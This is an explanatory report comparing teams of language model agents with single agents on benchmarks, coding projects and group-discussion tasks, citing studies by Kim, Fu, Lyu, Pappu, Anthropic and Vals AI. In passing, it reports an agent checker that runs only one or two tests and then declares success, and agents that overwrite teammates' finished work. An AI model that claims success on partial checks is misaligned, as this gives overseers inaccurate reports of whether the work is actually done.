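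Another approach is to combine the person's and the AI's separate judgments by a formula, so nobody has to decide when one should overrule the other. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that groups combining medical professionals and AI systems were more accurate than either alone. The professionals and the AI systems made different kinds of mistakes, which partly cancelled out.

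*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which people and language models predicted how well new ventures would do. Combining the best human forecaster with the best model was no better than the model alone, and adding weaker forecasters to strong ones generally made the predictions worse.

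## Language model teams on equal budgets: 260 configurations

Developers also build teams made up only of language models. The demanding test for such a team is to compare it with a single model on the same budget.

The members of these teams are language model agents. A language model by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by running it in a loop and giving it tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. The model writes a request, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model has seen, and the model decides what to do next. An agent asked for a company's profit margin might search for the annual report, open it, run a calculation and answer. All of this text must fit in the model's context window, which limits how much it can attend to at once.

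### Five arrangements, six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues, a group from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team.

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Average turns per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything in one loop | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Several agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them | 11.4 | 37.0% |
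| Centralised | A lead agent divides the task, and checks and combines what the subagents send back | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Decentralised | No leader; the agents read one another's work, debate it in rounds and settle on an answer | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | A lead agent directs the subagents, who can also message each other | 44.3 | 45.2% |

The 260 configurations used nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Nine models in five arrangements on four benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) make 180 configurations. Two more benchmarks added 80 rather than 90, because Anthropic had withdrawn one of the models by then.

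Every configuration used the same prompts and tools. The researchers also matched the total amount of reasoning, about 4,800 tokens per task on average, so each member of a team could reason for fewer rounds than an agent working alone. The next table lists the benchmarks in order of how well the single agent did. The changes are relative, so +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

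| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 31.8% | −35% (independent) to +9.2% (decentralised) |
| Terminal-Bench | Running a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | −19.2% (centralised), +1.7% (independent) |
| Finance Agent | Research for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +57% (independent) to +80.8% (centralised) |
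| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 52.2% | −14.9% (independent) to −2.1% (hybrid) |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% (independent) to −39.1% (hybrid) |
| Workbench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9% | −11% (independent) to +5.6% (decentralised) |

Averaged over all the benchmarks and kinds of team, the change was −0.3%. The effect ranged from a gain of four fifths to a loss of more than two thirds, so the average is of little use for choosing a team.

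The budgets were matched only for reasoning, and the hybrid team's messages seem to have come on top of that. By the study's figures, the single agent achieved five times as many successes per token as the hybrid team. The two solved nearly the same share of tasks, so the hybrid team must have used almost five times as many tokens per task. This advantage makes the teams' losses stronger evidence against them and their gains weaker evidence for them.

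### Work that splits and work that doesn't

Kim and colleagues read the records of individual runs to find out why results on the financial and Minecraft tasks differed so much. On a question about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then the company's filings, and then followed one lead after another, but its research was not broad enough. In the centralised team, one subagent researched news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effect on operations, and the lead agent combined their findings. None of the three subagents needed the others' results to start.

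A single agent made a diorite wall in Minecraft in three turns by looking up the recipe (six blocks of diorite), moving the blocks onto the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything useful to do. The other two added messages, which used up effort the team needed for the task.

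Task difficulty doesn't explain the contrast. On the researchers' own complexity scale, which runs from 0 to 1, the financial benchmark scores 0.41 and PlanCraft 0.42. The difference seems to come from whether each step depends on the one before. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the human experiments, in which groups did better when members could work on separate parts. But Kim and colleagues inferred it from benchmarks that also differ in subject, tools and length. They didn't test two versions of any benchmark that differed only in how well the work divides.

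Members of larger teams also have less of the budget for reasoning. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, roughly as 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 for n agents, which gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. Kim and colleagues conclude that under a fixed budget, members have too little left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four agents. Their own results for larger teams are less clear-cut. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, a weaker model, performance kept rising up to seven agents, while on Gemini 2.5 Pro the decentralised team peaked earlier.

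### Seventeen times the errors

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 in decentralised teams, 5.1 in hybrid teams and 4.4 in teams with a lead agent.

If a member of an independent team misreads a number, the mistake goes straight into the final output because no agent compares the answers. A lead agent reviews each subagent's work before using it and can catch contradictions between subagents. With a lead agent, 8.3% of answers left out something already established, compared with 24.1% in independent teams, and the rate of contradictions was 9.1% compared with 16.8%. Checking can also introduce errors. In hybrid teams, 12.4% of errors were coordination failures, such as a misunderstood message or conflicting assignments, compared with 1.8% in teams coordinated only by a lead agent.

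Independent teams failed 63% of the tasks, 1.2 times the single agent's 53%, and teams with a lead agent failed 54%. The larger figures, such as 17.2, are estimates, made from the token records, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not of how many more wrong answers a team gives. This is a strange thing to measure in independent teams, whose members never communicate and for which Kim and colleagues report no coordination failures. So the figures support having somebody check the work, but they are of little use for predicting how often a team will be wrong.

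### The 45% threshold

If a single agent solves 80 out of 100 tasks, a team can solve at most 20 more, and it may fail up to 80 that the agent solved. Teams should therefore help less as the single agent gets better.

Kim and colleagues put a number on this with a regression fitted to the results of all 260 configurations. In its formula, adding agents changes the predicted success in proportion to

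0.040 − 0.236 × b,

where b is how far the single agent's success lies above the average, in standard deviations. The expression is positive for weak single agents and reaches zero at b = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, more agents are predicted to do harm. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the rule was right for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

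The 45% figure is imprecise. The 0.040 estimate could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155, and that range alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

Kim and colleagues' defense of the threshold also has a problem. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark aren't independent. After correcting for this, they report that the single agent's success rate still matters, and they take this as confirmation. But the term that survives the correction only shows that every arrangement does better on tasks a single agent finds easy, which would be true even if teams were always a good idea. The 0.236 term in the formula above, which represents teams losing their advantage on such tasks, does not survive. A related term does, and it points the same way, since arrangements with high error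 amplification lose more where the single agent is strong.

Chance can also produce an apparent threshold. The two benchmarks behind the figure of 15 out of 16 used only 20 tasks per configuration, so a score near 45% is uncertain by about 11 points either way. The team looks better by comparison when the single agent happens to score low, and worse when the agent happens to score high, so some of the pattern would appear even if teams made no difference.

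A low single-agent score isn't enough for a team to succeed either. Single agents score well below 45% on three benchmarks, but teams show a large gain only on the financial one. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the version of the study that appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, calls the threshold a practical selection rule and doesn't claim it is universal, which seems about right.

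Mixing models didn't solve the problem. Hong and Page's argument suggests combining models that fail in different ways, and Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus. With a lead agent, the mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Without a leader, they scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger member. Strong subagents seemed to matter more than a strong leader.

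### Predicting the best arrangement

The whole formula explains 37% of the variance in success rates, compared with 52% in an earlier version of the study by Kim and colleagues, which had 180 configurations and four benchmarks. Yet the formula picks the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations that the researchers held back when fitting it. Choosing at random would be right 20% of the time.

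Both can be true, because choosing the better option only requires ranking the options correctly. Suppose the formula predicts 40% for a single agent and 50% for a team, and the real figures are 20% and 30%. Both predictions are 20 percentage points too high, but the formula still correctly favors the team.

The 87% is less impressive than it sounds because the held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks used for fitting. On PlanCraft, for example, every kind of team did much worse than the single agent on average, and a formula fitted to eight models' results there should easily predict this for a ninth. A rule that picks whatever worked best for the other models on the same benchmark would be a tougher comparison than random choice. The formula did not predict success rates well when Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark and predicted it from the other five, which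 is the situation of someone with a new kind of task.

Most of the formula's explanatory power also comes from variables that have nothing to do with how teams coordinate. A version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0% of the variance. The full version, which has 20 parameters, including overhead, redundancy and error amplification, explains 37.3%. Kim and colleagues say that the full version also scores best on AIC, a measure that penalises complexity, but it has the highest AIC of the four versions they compare, and lower values are better.

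The researchers gave each coordination measure a single value per arrangement and used it for all the benchmarks. Five arrangements are too few to separate the effects of five such measures. Similarly, the finding that teams suffer when a task needs many tools rests on six benchmarks with one tool count each. The researchers reason that members with a small share of the budget can't handle many tools well. But on Workbench, which has 16 tools, the most of any benchmark, the decentralised team did slightly better than the single agent.

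### Anthropic's research system

Companies that run teams of agents make a much stronger case for them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its own team in June 2025 in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. When a user asks a question, a lead agent writes a plan and saves it in case the agent's context window overflows. It then usually creates three to five subagents, each with its own context window, which search for different parts of the answer at the same time and send back what they find. The lead agent decides whether to search further, and a final agent adds the citations.

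A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the list, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed to find the answer.

Early versions of the system created 50 subagents for simple questions. When subagents were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each subagent a goal, an answer format and clear limits. The instructions also suggest one agent for looking up a fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

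### How much of the gain is extra computation?

Anthropic reports that, compared with an ordinary chat, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens and a team about 15 times as many, so the team used nearly four times as many as the single agent. In a separate analysis of a web-browsing test, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

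Extra tokens spent on repeated attempts could in principle account for the whole gain. Suppose a single agent gets a question right 30% of the time. A gain of 90% would raise this to 57%, while by Lorge and Solomon's formula at least one of four separate attempts would be right 76% of the time. In practice four attempts would achieve less, because the agent gets some questions wrong every time and somebody has to recognise the right answer among the four.

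*The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026) tested a single agent and a team on checking credit memos, which assess borrowers, against six requirements. The single agent checked all six in one call, while the team divided them among its members. When told to decide each requirement once, the team caught more defects than the single agent on three of the four models but raised more false alarms on all four. In a comparison Liu describes as exploratory, running the single agent three times and flagging whatever any run flagged gave a better balance of defects caught and false alarms avoided than the team did on the two Claude models.

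But some tasks involve more text than one agent's context window can hold. Finding the board members of every company in a sector may be one such task. The comparison with a single agent on the team's budget is then partly hypothetical, because one agent couldn't hold all the text at once. Spreading the work over several context windows gives the team an advantage beyond the time saved by working in parallel.

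Kim and colleagues hardly tested this situation. Their tasks allowed about 4,800 tokens of reasoning. On BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark closest to Anthropic's research test, teams gained 9.2% at best. The gap between 9% and 90% suggests that much of Anthropic's gain came from the larger budget and from questions that suit a team, but the models and tests also differed. Nobody outside the company can repeat the internal test, and Anthropic doesn't report how a single agent would have done with four times the tokens.

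### Six team designs on ten benchmarks

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt six published team designs around the same model, GPT-4.1, with the same tools and scoring. They ran everything three times on ten benchmarks, which cover mathematics, reading, programming and following instructions and have 3,302 questions in total. Each agent had the same step limit, but the researchers didn't fix the total budget, and they recorded how much each design used.

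| System | How it works | Correct | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent in charge throughout | 76.7% | 23,700 |
| EvoAgent | Generates variations of its agents' instructions | 79.7% | 30,000 |
| ChatEval | Agents with assigned roles discuss the question | 74.9% | 103,000 |
| LLM-Debate | Agents propose answers and debate them | 74.7% | 33,000 |
| Jarvis | A controller plans the task and hands out the parts | 69.3% | 8,700 |
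| CAMEL | Agents play set roles and talk in a set order | 68.6% | 7,700 |
| AutoGen | Agents solve the task in conversation | 67.9% | 11,600 |

Five of the six teams did worse than the single agent in every run. One of them, ChatEval, scored lower even though it used more than four times as many tokens as the single agent. The three weakest teams used less than half as many tokens as the single agent, so they might have done better with an equal budget.

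EvoAgent beat the single agent in all three runs, by about 3 points. Of its roughly 100 additional correct answers, 65 came from one benchmark of reasoning puzzles. It used fewer tokens than the single agent on that benchmark, so the gain there can't come from extra computation. It may come from better instructions, which a single agent could also use. Fu and colleagues say that separating the effect of instructions from that of teamwork would take further experiments.

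A team beat the single agent in 21 of the 60 comparisons in this study. By the 45% threshold, no team should have helped, because the single agent scored above 45% on all ten benchmarks. All six teams beat the single agent on one of the programming benchmarks, and ChatEval scored 85% on following instructions, compared with 63% for the single agent. Most of the ten benchmarks consist of questions that need few steps, and Kim and colleagues expect teams to do better on such questions than on long tasks with tools.

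Fu and colleagues therefore also tested GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve searching the web and reading files, though they ran it only once. The single agent solved 37.6% of them, well below the threshold. Three of the six teams did better, led by Jarvis, which solved 46.7% and used fewer tokens. EvoAgent used more than three times as many tokens as the single agent and scored slightly lower. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, the single agent solved 30.9% and all six teams did worse, by about 5 to 13 points, including the three that had beaten it with GPT-4.1. So a low single-agent score didn't guarantee that a team would help.

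The best result on GAIA came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which was outside the main comparison and creates subagents as it needs them. Running on GPT-4.1, it solved 66.7% of the tasks with about a ninth of the single agent's tokens. This suggests that the software around the model can matter more than whether there is one agent or several. It isn't evidence that teams themselves help, because the two systems also differ in many other ways, including how many steps they may take.

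On 371 school mathematics problems, the researchers compared the first answer from ChatEval's mathematics expert with the team's final answer. Discussion corrected 6 wrong answers but made 36 right answers wrong, a net loss of 30.

### Folding the subagents back in

Anthropic's advice has grown more cautious. *Building multi-agent systems* (January 2026) reports that some customers spent months on elaborate teams, then found that better instructions for a single agent did just as well. In the company's tests, teams typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. Anthropic recommends a team when material from one part of the job would clutter the context window for the rest, when parts can run in parallel, or when one agent would have too many tools or conflicting instructions.

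The article also warns against dividing work by job title, with one agent to plan, one to write the program and one to test it. Each handover passes on only a summary, so the tester doesn't know why the programmer made a certain choice. In one of Anthropic's experiments with such roles, the subagents used more tokens on coordination than on the work. The article suggests dividing work by what each agent needs to know, so that whoever writes a feature also tests it. An independent checker is an exception, because it needs only the finished work and a list of requirements. But it may run one or two tests and declare success unless it is instructed to run them all.

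By October 2026, Anthropic was advising customers to replace some teams with a single agent that loads instructions and tools only when it needs them. Its *Building agents* (2026) covers when to merge subagents back into the main agent. Anthropic says the single agent can improve quality while reducing cost and delay. This design weakens one of the reasons the company gave in January for using a team, since an agent that looks up its tools doesn't have to keep them all in its context.

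According to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German report on the article, many companies had built systems that resemble their organisation charts, with different departments each contributing a subagent, such as one for invoices, another for shipping and a third for returns. Details got lost between subagents, their tasks overlapped, and each department tested its own part while nobody measured the overall result. One customer found a single agent about twice as fast as its team of agents.

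Anthropic doesn't name the customers. A company that makes this change both removes the subagents and reorganises how the agent gets its instructions, so its results can't show which of the two helped. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) extends the work of Kim and colleagues to agents that deal with a user, and concludes that the burden of proof lies with whoever proposes the team.

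## Software built by agent teams: speed, cost and quality

Programming is a convenient test of agent teams because speed and cost are easy to measure and automated tests can check whether the software works. In the study by Kim and colleagues, every kind of team did worse than a single agent at fixing reported faults in software. But a fix usually changes only a few lines in one place (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*), so there is little work to share. Building a whole program gives a team much more work to divide.

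### How much faster five agents can be

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that they can share. The same limit applies to a team of agents. Suppose one agent would need 100 minutes for a job, and five agents can divide 90 of those minutes equally. They finish that part in 18 minutes, the other 10 minutes stay as they were, and the whole job takes 28 minutes, which is about 3.6 times as fast. In general, if a share p of the work can run in parallel, n agents need (1 − p) + p/n of the original time, so

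speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

This formula is called Amdahl's law. It leaves out the cost of coordination, so it gives the most that a team could gain.

| Share of the work that can run in parallel | Two agents | Five agents | Any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.8 times as fast | 3.6 | at most 10 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.7 | at most 2 |
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | at most 1.25 |

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, published in *PNAS* in November 2026, compares this law with the speed of real teams. One to five copies of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a small software library of 20 short functions. Some of the functions formed a chain, in which agents had to finish each function before starting the next. The chain had 2, 10 or 16 functions, matching the three rows of the table. An ordinary program assigned the functions before the run and gave the whole chain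 to one agent.

With a chain of 2, teams were only 2.19 times as fast as one agent. With a chain of 16, they were 1.13 times as fast on average, which is near the limit, but they used 5.83 times as many tokens.

The teams could have gained more speed than Amdahl's law suggests. The law assumes that the other agents wait while one does the sequential part, but here they could write the independent functions in the meantime. Suppose every function takes one step. With a chain of 10, one agent needs ten steps for the chain, and the other four can write the remaining ten functions in that time. The team could therefore finish in ten steps instead of twenty, which is twice as fast, compared with 1.7 times under Amdahl's law. With a chain of 2, five agents could write four functions each and finish five times as fast.

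### When agents pick their own work

In a second experiment, the agents chose functions for themselves and discussed who would do what. The median speed-up was 0.88, compared with 1.36 when the program assigned the work, so a typical team was slower than one agent. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round, and one planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. In other runs, agents edited the same file at once, replaced a teammate's finished work, or started a function before the ones it depended on were ready.

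Copies of one model that read the same text tend to make the same choice, so their work is likely to collide. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game together at the same moment. Eighteen of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name.

Agents that organise themselves also exchange more messages. Five agents can form ten pairs, all of which may need to talk, but if four of them report to the fifth, only four pairs need to. In one run, 45% of the replies did nothing to advance the work. An agent with nothing to do wrote that it would "stand by and cheer them on", and in another run an agent sent the same message 13 rounds in a row.

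A disadvantage of assigning work is that nobody can take over from a slow member. In a typical round with assigned work, the slowest agent finished 2.64 seconds after the average one, compared with 1.42 seconds when agents could pick up each other's unfinished functions. But conflicts and messages evidently took more time than this flexibility saved.

The comparison favours self-organised teams because the researchers reran attempts that took too long and left out any that still failed. All 91 reruns were for teams that chose their own work. But the comparison also favours assigned work, because the program that assigned the functions had a complete list of them and knew which depended on which. Few real projects start with such a list. A lead agent would have to spend time writing one and might get it wrong.

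Newer models seem better at working without assignments. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of the agents' changes that made it into the shared program fell steeply as the group grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes in, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 got a high share of its changes in while also doing real work on common files. All the games were bad, and Anthropic thinks models still need a lot of human direction for this kind of work.

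### Dividing the code by what depends on what

Some of the same researchers tried to combine assigning work with letting agents choose it. In Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026), *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, a lead agent lists the subtasks and what each depends on. Any agent can then take a subtask that is ready or propose a new one, and the lead can take work away from an agent that has stalled. Teams of five working this way averaged 80% on three kinds of task, compared with 70% for teams whose lead handed out all the work and 74% for teams without a lead. They used a little over half as many tokens as the arrangement with the next-lowest token use. But every arrangement had five agents, so the experiment didn't test whether one agent would have done as well.

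Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, do make that comparison. Their system, Co-Coder, first has a model outline every file in the planned program and what it will use from the others. It then looks for the division of files among agents that minimises

W + α × C,

where W is the length of the longest sequence of work in which each step has to wait for the last, C is how much information has to pass between agents, and α sets how much the passing of information matters. Giving everything to one agent makes C zero and W as long as possible. Giving each file to a different agent shortens W but makes C large.

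Suppose a shop's website needs a settings file that every other file uses, three payment files that use one another, three search files that do the same, and a main file that joins everything. Co-Coder would give the settings file to one agent, the payment files to another, the search files to a third and the main file to a fourth. Each agent starts a file as soon as the files it depends on are finished.

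On 18 Python projects averaging 2,371 lines, Co-Coder was 2.1 times as fast as a sequential version that wrote one file at a time, cost 35% less and passed 14 percentage points more of the tests. A simpler system that also divided the work by file was 1.56 times as fast as the sequential version but cost 60% more. The teams built into Claude Code were the fastest, but their code passed fewer tests than the sequential version's. The three systems divided the work differently, and only Co-Coder improved speed, cost and quality.

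The arrangement of a team matters even when the model and task stay the same. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) compared ten arrangements and found that changing the arrangement could move a score by more than 30 points and double the time taken. Pipelines with fixed stages did best, and heavy supervision by managers made results worse. The study included only about ten runs of each arrangement, 100 in all.

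### Fifty web apps

Vals AI, which benchmarks AI models, tested teams on work closer to a commercial project. In *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (October 2026), it had GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 web applications from written specifications. Agents that control a browser then tested each finished app, and the app's score is the share of tests it passed.

Each model built all 50 apps alone and as a team, at two settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. In a team, a lead agent could run up to five subagents at once and was told to split the work into independent parts, delegate them, and then assemble and check the result.

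| Model and effort | Score: alone | Score: team | Cost per app: alone | Cost per app: team | Minutes: alone | Minutes: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, max | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 | 74.7 | 174.1 |

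Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents. Only one of the four differences in score, the 7.3 points that Sol's team gained at medium effort, was statistically significant. The other three, from −0.3 to +3.4 points, could easily be chance, though the teams may still have made a difference. For Opus at max effort, for example, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3. Each set-up ran only once. Averaging over 50 apps removes much of the luck, but the figure for any single app could change on a second run.

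Spending the team's money on more reasoning for a single Sol agent would have raised the score about as much. Sol alone scored 77.6% for $1.22 and 89% for $4.82. A straight line between those results gives about 83.5% at $3.07, the price of the medium-effort team, which scored 84.9%. The team's real advantage was speed, since it finished in 12 minutes and the single agent at max effort took 38. Opus alone at medium effort scored higher than Sol in any set-up and cost less than Sol alone at max effort. On score and cost, switching models would have been better than adding agents.

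Sol's lead divided the app among parallel subagents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. At max effort, its team was 1.4 times as fast as the single agent. Opus's lead usually started by writing a description of how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in waves. Each wave had to wait for the previous one, and the Opus teams took longer than the single agent at both settings.

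### Why rereading costs so much

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so each time an agent acts, the software sends the model the whole conversation again, including the specification, the files it has opened and the results of its earlier actions. Providers store text they have already processed and charge less when it is sent again, but the cost still adds up over many calls. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens of new input and $0.20 per million for stored text, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*.

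Suppose an agent rereads a 30,000-token specification and its whole conversation on every call, and each call adds 1,000 tokens. Over 100 calls, it reads about 8 million tokens. Five subagents making 20 calls each read only about 4 million between them, because their conversations stay short. Dividing the work can therefore reduce rereading, which may help explain why Co-Coder cost less than its sequential version. But each subagent also has to explore the project, test its part and fit it to the others. If this brings each one to 60 calls, the five read about 18 million tokens between them.

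Opus's teams at max effort were a case of the second sort. The subagents reread a median of 224 million stored tokens per app and the lead reread 17 million, compared with 55 million for the single agent. Vals AI attributes most of the extra cost to this rereading. But at Franzen's prices, rereading costs about $48 for the team and $11 for the single agent, which accounts for only $37 of the $98 difference. The token counts are medians and the costs are means, so a few very long runs may explain part of the gap. The rest would come from new text, which costs far more with Opus, at $5 per million tokens to store and $20 per million to write.

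### One agent with the team's budget

Lyu and colleagues compared teams and single agents at equal cost. They used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, on 60 randomly drawn tasks that each required building a whole program or library. The agents couldn't see the tests that scored their work. On half the tasks, they could run a finished copy of the program, without seeing its code, and compare its output with their own. The team's lead could use up to 20 subagents but didn't have to.

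Teams passed about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the tests than a single agent, but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. Lyu and colleagues also scored the work every few minutes so they could compare teams and single agents at equal cost, and found that the single agent did as well as the team or better.

Among the tasks with a program to copy, the gain from subagents was larger on hard ones. On one hard task, a tool for managing databases, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 47% alone and 77% with subagents. The single agent had stopped as soon as its own checks passed. When the researchers told it to try out the original program thoroughly before writing any code, and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing, it reached 75% at a fraction of the team's cost. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which works longer before it stops, reached 88% alone on the same task, and subagents added only 2 points.

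Lyu and colleagues had teams and single agents work on three hard tasks for up to 20 hours of agent time, without letting either stop early. Team runs with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $500 on average. Late in the runs, the teams overtook the single agents at equal cost, unless the team's code broke. Single agents kept making small edits to the same code as their conversations grew, and restarting them with an empty conversation led to faster early progress on all three tasks. The teams also split their code into more files and shorter functions, and the gap was largest on a program where the single agent had put nearly everything in one file. Restarting a single agent now and then can therefore give a developer some of a team's benefit, though probably not all of it.

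Adding an agent doesn't always improve quality, even when teams are compared at equal elapsed time regardless of how much computation they use. *AgentRoom* (2026) gives agents a workspace where they can edit the same files at once. On one task that took about nine minutes, a single Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent scored 0.544 out of 1 for quality. Two agents scored 0.669 with twice the computation, and three scored 0.553 with nearly three times the computation. Two agents that worked in parallel and merged their work scored 0.456. A language model assigned these scores on a single task, so the differences may not be reliable.

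### Sixteen agents and a compiler

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described a much larger project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. In two weeks, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line C compiler, which translates programs written in C into instructions that a processor can run. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000.

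The team had no lead agent. An agent claimed a task by putting a small text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control software made the second choose another. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes, sent back the result and deleted the text file. A new session with an empty conversation then started on the next task. Carlini gave some agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

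This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could pick a different one. Once it passed 99% of them, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile. Progress stopped when the agents moved on to the Linux kernel. Compiling it is one big task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Almost none of the work could now run in parallel, so, as Amdahl's law predicts, sixteen agents did no better than one.

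Carlini got the agents making progress again by changing the task. He wrote a script that compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new one. If the resulting system ran, the new compiler had handled its files correctly; otherwise, the script could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault. Agents working on different files found different bugs and could fix them at the same time. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler handled a particular pair of files, and finding those required another method.

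The finished compiler can build a version of Linux that starts on three types of processor. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini lists several weaknesses, including that the compiler's programs run less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off, and that the compiler relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors.

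Carlini didn't have a single agent attempt the same project, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the team built a better or cheaper compiler than one agent would have. The team almost certainly finished sooner. If all 16 agents worked throughout the two weeks, one agent at the same pace would have needed about seven months. More agents might not have helped much by the end, when new features and fixes often broke parts that already worked. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the remaining weaknesses but didn't fully succeed, and concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

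## When discussion loses the expert and when it finds new answers

Programmers can settle many disagreements by running tests, but a team that answers questions often has no test to run, so its members have to decide whose answer to believe. Two studies from 2026 reached apparently opposite conclusions about how well language models do this. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, from February, teams failed to use much of what their best-informed member knew. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams*, from September, teams found right answers that none of their members had found alone. Four researchers, including the first author, Aneesh Pappu, worked on both.

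### One expert among four

In the February experiments, four models first answered alone. They then shared their answers, discussed them for four rounds and answered separately again. The team's answer was whatever the majority chose at the end.

Some of the tasks came from organisational psychology. In one, a crew that has crash-landed on the Moon ranks 15 pieces of equipment by how much they would help it survive. NASA supplied the right ranking. A similar task is set after a fire on a yacht. In the third, the team ranks four candidates for student president. The facts that all members share point to the wrong candidate, and the team needs facts that only some members have to identify the best one.

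The researchers created an expert by giving one member the information behind the right ranking. A team's error is the sum of how many places each item is from its correct position, so an item that belongs first but is ranked third adds 2. Random rankings would have an average error of about 75 for 15 items and 5 for four candidates.

Pappu and colleagues distinguish between a team's failure to identify its expert and its failure to use that expert. A team had trouble identifying the expert if it does better when told who the expert is, and it has trouble using the expert if, even with that information, it does worse than the expert would alone.

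| Task | Expert alone | Team not told who the expert is | Team told | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht fire | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

On the two survival tasks, telling teams who the expert was made almost no difference, so their problem was almost entirely in using the expert rather than identifying the expert. On the election task, telling them closed a little under half of the gap. Teams that didn't know who the expert was did worse on that task than a random order would, because three of the four members had only the misleading facts.

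In the last column, four experts talking under the same rules did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion does not simply garble what the members know. However, the researchers ran only nine of these conversations per task.

The researchers also split the expert's information among the four team members and compared the team with a single agent outside it that had all the information. This tests whether members can pool what they know. Telling members who knew what cut the excess error from 66% to 17% on the election task, but on the Moon task the excess error stayed at about 110%.

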